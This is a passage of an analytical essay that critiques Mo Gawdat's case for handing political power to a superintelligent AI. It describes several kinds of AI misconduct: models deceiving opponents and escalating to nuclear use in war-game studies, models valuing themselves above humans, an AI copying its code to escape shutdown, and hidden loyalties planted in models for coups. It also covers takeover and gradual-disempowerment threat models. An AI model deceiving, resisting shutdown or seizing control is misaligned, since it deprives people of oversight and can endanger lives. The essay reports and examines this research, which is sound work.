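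He also told Bartlett that AIs don't see themselves as speaking Chinese. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested models as advisers to a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a ten-round crisis, changing only the language. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Multiple-choice questions leave little room for the kind of settlement Gawdat has in mind. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options on a sample of questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. The result favours his view, though the sample is small.

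Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, came closer to letting one AI talk to another. He had copies of a model play a game in which each side chose each round to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for a side was to attack a peaceful opponent, the worst was to be attacked while doing nothing, and peace on both sides was better than war on both sides. He ran each version of the game 20 times with each of four models.

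| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two sides, no messages, unknown length | 65% |
| Two sides with messages, unknown length | 42.5% |
| Three sides, no messages, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two sides, no messages, known to last ten rounds | 100% |

Two AIs went to war less often when they could send each other messages, as Gawdat would expect, but they still went to war in over two-fifths of the games with messages. Each message arrived a round after it was sent, and 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in the first round, before either side had read anything. The prospect of talking therefore seems to have helped more than anything the models said. Faster communication would not have prevented the first-round wars, because the attacker did not wait for a reply.

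Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found much more violence. He had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced its intended move and then privately chose its actual one. In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and in 76% the conflict reached threats of an all-out nuclear strike. The models could also choose from eight kinds of concession, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but they never did.

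The models also used their announcements to deceive. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 built trust by doing what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low. In the middle range of the escalation ladder, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time, so an enemy would have been deceived even if it had received the messages in a microsecond.

Payne describes his scenarios as deliberately artificial. Every game had a winner and a loser, so two AIs could not both win by making peace, and the many turns gave each model many chances to use a weapon. That helps to explain why his results look so much worse than those of Jensen and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost never recommended a nuclear strike in Jensen's questionnaire, but in Payne's games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time without a deadline and every time with one. The model was equally intelligent throughout,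 but its conduct depended on the situation and on what counted as winning.

Neither study had human players for comparison, although Gawdat claims that AI would do better than people. Payne cites a 2024 war game by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models handled a crisis between the United States and China significantly more aggressively than national security experts did. In another 2024 experiment, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, all five models escalated at first and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Human leaders have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

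Gawdat could reply that none of these models was superintelligent and that they are still in the dip of his curve. He may be right. In Chupilkin's games, GPT-5 went to war 96% of the time and the smaller GPT-5 Mini 75%, which is consistent with a dip. But the curve yields no prediction, because he can place any model that behaves badly in the dip and say that any model that behaves well is past it.

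### What larger models value

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied how AI models' preferences change as the models grow. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made each model choose one outcome from each pair. For each model, they then gave every outcome an average score and a spread, and checked how well these predicted the model's choices. If the gap between two average scores is large compared with their spreads, the model should nearly always pick the outcome with the higher score.

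The larger models had more consistent preferences. A model's preferences are inconsistent if it prefers a first outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed such a loop. But consistency did not make the preferences good. Mazeika and colleagues found cases in which models valued themselves above humans and others in which their values were opposed to particular individuals. These findings fit the orthogonality thesis better than they fit Gawdat's curve.

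The method is limited because the models had to answer "A" or "B" and could not say that they had no preference. Their stated choices also may not predict what they would do. Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first one, but other studies of opinion surveys, cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that models' answers also change with the wording and format. The result is good evidence that larger models answer such questions more consistently, but weaker evidence that they have settled values they would act on.

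The same study offers some support for Gawdat's view on upbringing. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people who deliberate on public questions. The model's political bias fell, and the change carried over to situations not covered in the training. So it seems possible to teach a model better values. But researchers chose these values and trained the model to adopt them; it did not absorb them from the good behaviour of billions of people online. A company or a government could do the same with values of its own.

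## Loss of control and consent: the worries he sets aside

Gawdat sees a full handover to AI as "our salvation", though he knows many people see it as the moment when AI might wipe out humanity. In The Singju Post's transcript, he tells Bartlett that human stupidity, not intelligence, is working against us, and that people will cause more trouble by staying in control than AI might cause. He says he has enough evidence to argue this, but his evidence is a list of human failures and his belief that intelligence avoids waste, neither of which shows how likely an AI is to go wrong.

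Nobody has a good figure for those odds. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. These are three-year-old guesses. The question is also awkward for Gawdat because it groups permanent disempowerment with extinction, and he is proposing a benevolent form of permanent disempowerment.

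A 10% risk could still be worth taking if human rule is bad enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all years under human government are bad, and that an AI ruler has a 10% chance of being bad and staying in power forever. Suppose also that testing the AI for ten years first cuts the chance of a bad one to 2%. The table compares four choices, and in the last row people can replace a bad AI with a good one after ten years.

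| Choice | Bad years expected in 100 | Bad years expected in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rule throughout | 50 | 500 |
| Hand over now, no way back | 10 | 100 |
| Test for ten years, then hand over, no way back | 6.8 | 24.8 |
| Hand over now, with a way back | 1 | 1 |

Gawdat's handover beats human rule on these figures, so its irreversibility alone is not enough to reject it. But testing first does better still, and its lead grows with time because waiting adds a fixed five bad years, while a permanent mistake keeps adding more. The table also counts a bad year under AI as no worse than a bad year under a human government. If the bad AI killed everyone, the 10% would matter far more.

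Gawdat would probably answer that rivals will not wait ten years. He may be right, but in that case leaders would hand over power before anybody knew whether the AI was fit to govern.

### Why a bad AI ruler might stay

People can get rid of a bad government because it depends on them. Voters can dismiss it, and where there are no elections, soldiers and officials can stop obeying. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days. Dictators also die, as Stalin and Franco did, and their successors often change course. An AI ruler need not die, and if robots do the policing and software runs the administration, there may be no one who could bring it down by refusing to obey.

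An AI might also resist being switched off. Gawdat comes close to saying so in the Info-Tech Research Group interview, where he imagines an AI that notices a tidal wave approaching its data centre, feels something like fear and tries to move its code to another data centre. An AI that could do that could also escape engineers trying to unplug it. Gawdat doesn't expect AIs to be obedient either, and he blames human arrogance for the idea that they would say "whatever you want, master".

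His advice on regulation doesn't fit a ruling AI. He wants governments to regulate how people use AI and leave its design alone, because nobody can design a hammer that drives nails but cannot kill, while the law can punish a killer who uses one. Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* ends with this comparison. It fits an AI that someone uses as a tool, but a ruling AI would have no user for a court to punish, and people would depend mostly on its design for protection.

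### Takeover, with and without malice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the bad outcome is close to certain with current methods. Engineers train a modern AI by rewarding behaviour rather than writing its aims line by line, so it may pick up aims that produce good behaviour in training but different behaviour once it has more power. Similarly, people evolved a taste for sugar because it provided energy, then invented sweeteners that provide none. A superintelligence whose aims had drifted in this way would use the planet's materials for its own projects, and people would die as a side effect.

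Such an AI would not need an army to begin taking control. *On visions of a good future for humanity* starts from the premise that it would out-think whole companies and societies as well as individuals, and so could take over every key decision about civilisation.

Gawdat can fairly reply that Yudkowsky and Soares are more certain than the evidence allows. The aims of models trained on human writing may drift less than the sweetener example suggests. But he is recommending a permanent handover, so he has to show that the chance of disaster is small, which takes much more than showing that disaster is uncertain.

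Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has views closer to Gawdat's. Gawdat, who interviewed Hinton for a documentary, says he loves him. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that people would not manage to keep smarter AIs submissive and should try to give them something like maternal instincts. A baby gets its way with a far more capable mother because she cares about it. Like Gawdat, Hinton accepts that AI will be stronger than people, but he thinks researchers will have to build the caring in, and he said he did not know how. He has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%.

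Gawdat compares people to Superman's parents, while Hinton compares them to a baby with AI as its mother. Hinton's plan might keep people alive and well, but they would have no more say over how they are governed than a baby has over where its family lives.

### Owners who use AI to seize power

Even a perfectly obedient AI could be used to end democracy. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone seizing power has always needed the help of many other people, any of whom might refuse, and that AI could do those people's work. They describe three dangers. A head of state could deploy military AI that is loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone inside a company could give a model a hidden loyalty that tests miss, and the model could then spread through the government. A small group could also have sole use of the best AI for strategy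 and hacking.

This directly threatens Gawdat's transition. He expects leaders to give AI command of their forces, and he expects it to keep answering to them for a long time. A president in that position would no longer need the generals who might have stopped him. Gawdat sees part of the danger himself, since he expects the owners of AI to keep it from everyone else. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a related tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy so radically that democratic institutions break.

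Gawdat would answer that a superintelligent AI will refuse such orders. Davidson and colleagues similarly propose that developers train AI not to help with coups, but the plotters may be the people doing the training. Neither side has solved the harder problem that an AI independent enough to overrule a president who is planning a coup may also overrule one who is lawfully trying to switch it off. If engineers reduce the risk from the AI by making it more obedient, they increase the risk from its owners.

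### A handover that nobody chooses

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower route to losing control in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose less by neglecting people. Each step in this handover makes sense to whoever takes it, and anyone who refuses falls behind. Losses in one area also speed up losses in others, because people with less money have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to protect their incomes.

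Gawdat describes much the same problem when he predicts that owners will pay the unemployed less and less. He also gave Bartlett a small, everyday example, predicting that people will soon let an AI assistant book their travel and that this will be fine until it picks an airline because somebody earns a commission. He said he would not be able to catch this because he would have handed the task over completely.

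He expects this period to end when AI stops answering to selfish owners. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world where that may never happen. Thousands of AIs serve companies and ministries, each doing its job well, but none has the task of looking after humanity. Gawdat could say that the one global "brain" he predicts would take on that task, but then the outcome depends almost entirely on how the brain comes about and who shapes it. His travel example also counts against him, because if people cannot check an AI that books a flight, they would find it much harder to check one that ran a country.

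### Whether governing well would be enough

Bartlett asked whether people were basically going to elect AI leaders to rule over them, and Gawdat replied, "I don't see any other choice." If he is right, even a vote for a kind and competent AI would only approve a handover of power that rivalry had already made unavoidable.

In one of Gawdat's own examples of life under such a ruler, the AI bans Bartlett from flying between London and California. There may be good reasons for that rule, and democracies forbid plenty of things too, but if a parliament banned the flights, Bartlett could campaign for a party that promised to lift the ban.

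In the other, stranger example, Gawdat imagined that a universal basic income had become too expensive, so governments put each person in a room of one metre by three with a headset and a sedative. People would sleep 23 hours a day and live whole lifetimes in a virtual world. He called this creepy, then said it was "the most humane way of handling UBI". He added that it would be even more humane not to force anyone, and that a few people might go on "roaming the jungles". Consent matters, but someone with no job and a shrinking income would not have much of a choice.

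The philosopher David Estlund makes the classic case against rule by the wise in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He grants that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them the right to do it. A doctor may know what you should eat but has no right to force you to eat it. Estlund calls the leap from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He holds that political power needs a justification that people of every reasonable point of view could accept, and that reasonable people will always disagree about who is wise. The same objection would apply to a superintelligence, because people would have to agree that it was good as well as clever.

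John Danaher calls rule by algorithm "algocracy". In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that decisions, however accurate, are legitimate only if the people they affect can follow and take part in them. A tenant refused housing by a human official can ask for the reasons and dispute them. An AI with what Gawdat calls an IQ of 60,000 may give reasons that no lawyer can assess.

Richard Arneson holds that democracy is justified only by its results, so people should adopt another system if it reliably did better. Gawdat needs a view of this kind. It would answer Estlund, but it would also require, before the handover, good evidence about the results.

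Gawdat raises another difficulty with consent, though he doesn't connect it to his proposal. He told Nielson that AI has "mastered human manipulation", and that a chatbot presents one answer as the truth where Google once gave many links. A ruling AI could probably use such manipulation to win public approval, so a 90% vote in its favour would be weak evidence that people would have agreed if left to think for themselves.

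### How much consent people give now

Gawdat has a good reply, which is that hardly anyone consented to the present system either. David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who stays in his country no more consents to its government than a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Billions of people now live under governments they cannot vote out. Gawdat makes a similar complaint about technology companies, whose "unelected individuals" decided without asking him that a machine should answer when he rings a call centre.

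The reply is strongest for people who live under a dictator, since they would have no vote to lose if an AI replaced him. It is weaker for voters in a democracy, who never chose their constitution but can change the government and, with more effort, the constitution too. Gawdat's complaint about the call centre would also apply to his own proposal, which would give an unelected AI control over far more than call-centre staffing.

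In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) centres her objection on self-determination, warning that even optimistic visions of life after AGI leave little room for it. According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), she also argues that people who gave up oversight could not know whether the AI was still on their side, and that a permanent transfer would bind later generations. The last point holds even if everyone alive today votes for the handover, because their grandchildren could not vote to end it.

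A partial remedy would be to give AI power only for a fixed term. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. A time limit would address Teslo's worry about later generations, if people could still enforce it when the term ended.

### Who has answered Gawdat

Only a few people have responded to Gawdat himself. Bartlett nearly agreed with him about a single world AI but worried about unintended consequences. Nielson was more uneasy. He said that either the powerful would choose a more virtuous path, which he thought unlikely, or the machine would have to "take the keys away from us", and he heard "a terrifying undercurrent" in that. In a long reply, Gawdat eventually returned to his argument from physics, which he said meant that an AI rejecting its parents' views was not "an invitation to worry". He was making a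 claim about how well the AI would use power, although Nielson's worry was about who holds it.

The press mostly overlooked Gawdat's proposal. Burleigh's article for Fortune led with job losses. Further down, it reported Gawdat's call for AI to replace "evil" leaders, without quoting anyone who disagreed. Gizmodo covered the dystopia he predicts but left out the handover of power to AI that is supposed to end it.

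Other writers address the idea without discussing Gawdat. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema magazine, James O'Sullivan (2025) calls the forecasts of people such as Altman and Elon Musk "politics masked as predictions". He argues that talk of an all-powerful future AI makes its builders look indispensable and draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. Gawdat shares O'Sullivan's distrust of those builders, but he may help them more than he intends by telling the public that a handover is coming whatever they do.

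By late 2026 the idea had a name, handoverism, and a following among people who build AI. Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI lab who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He doesn't prefer this outcome but likes it better than everyone dying, and she found that many in San Francisco count it among the better possibilities. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that Teslo estimates 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, though this is her own estimate and not a poll. These supporters share Gawdat's conclusion, but many of them fear superintelligence and hope for a kind one, while he thinks kindness comes with the intelligence.

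The heads of the labs deny that they want this. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejected the idea in late November, though Williams thinks the company's statements suggest otherwise. Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman said that month that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that such statements amount to a plan. He thinks a handover is deeply unwanted, but he knows of no alternative that isn't at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. If he is right, Gawdat has correctly seen where the labs are heading, and people who oppose a handover would have to stop superintelligence from being built.

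Williams says the general public strongly opposes a handover, but people's answers depend on what they think they are giving up. In 2021, before ChatGPT, researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national MPs and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% supported the idea, including 66% of Spaniards, while 69% of British respondents opposed it. People would still hold the remaining seats, so someone could support the proposal out of irritation with politicians and still refuse an AI that nobody could remove.
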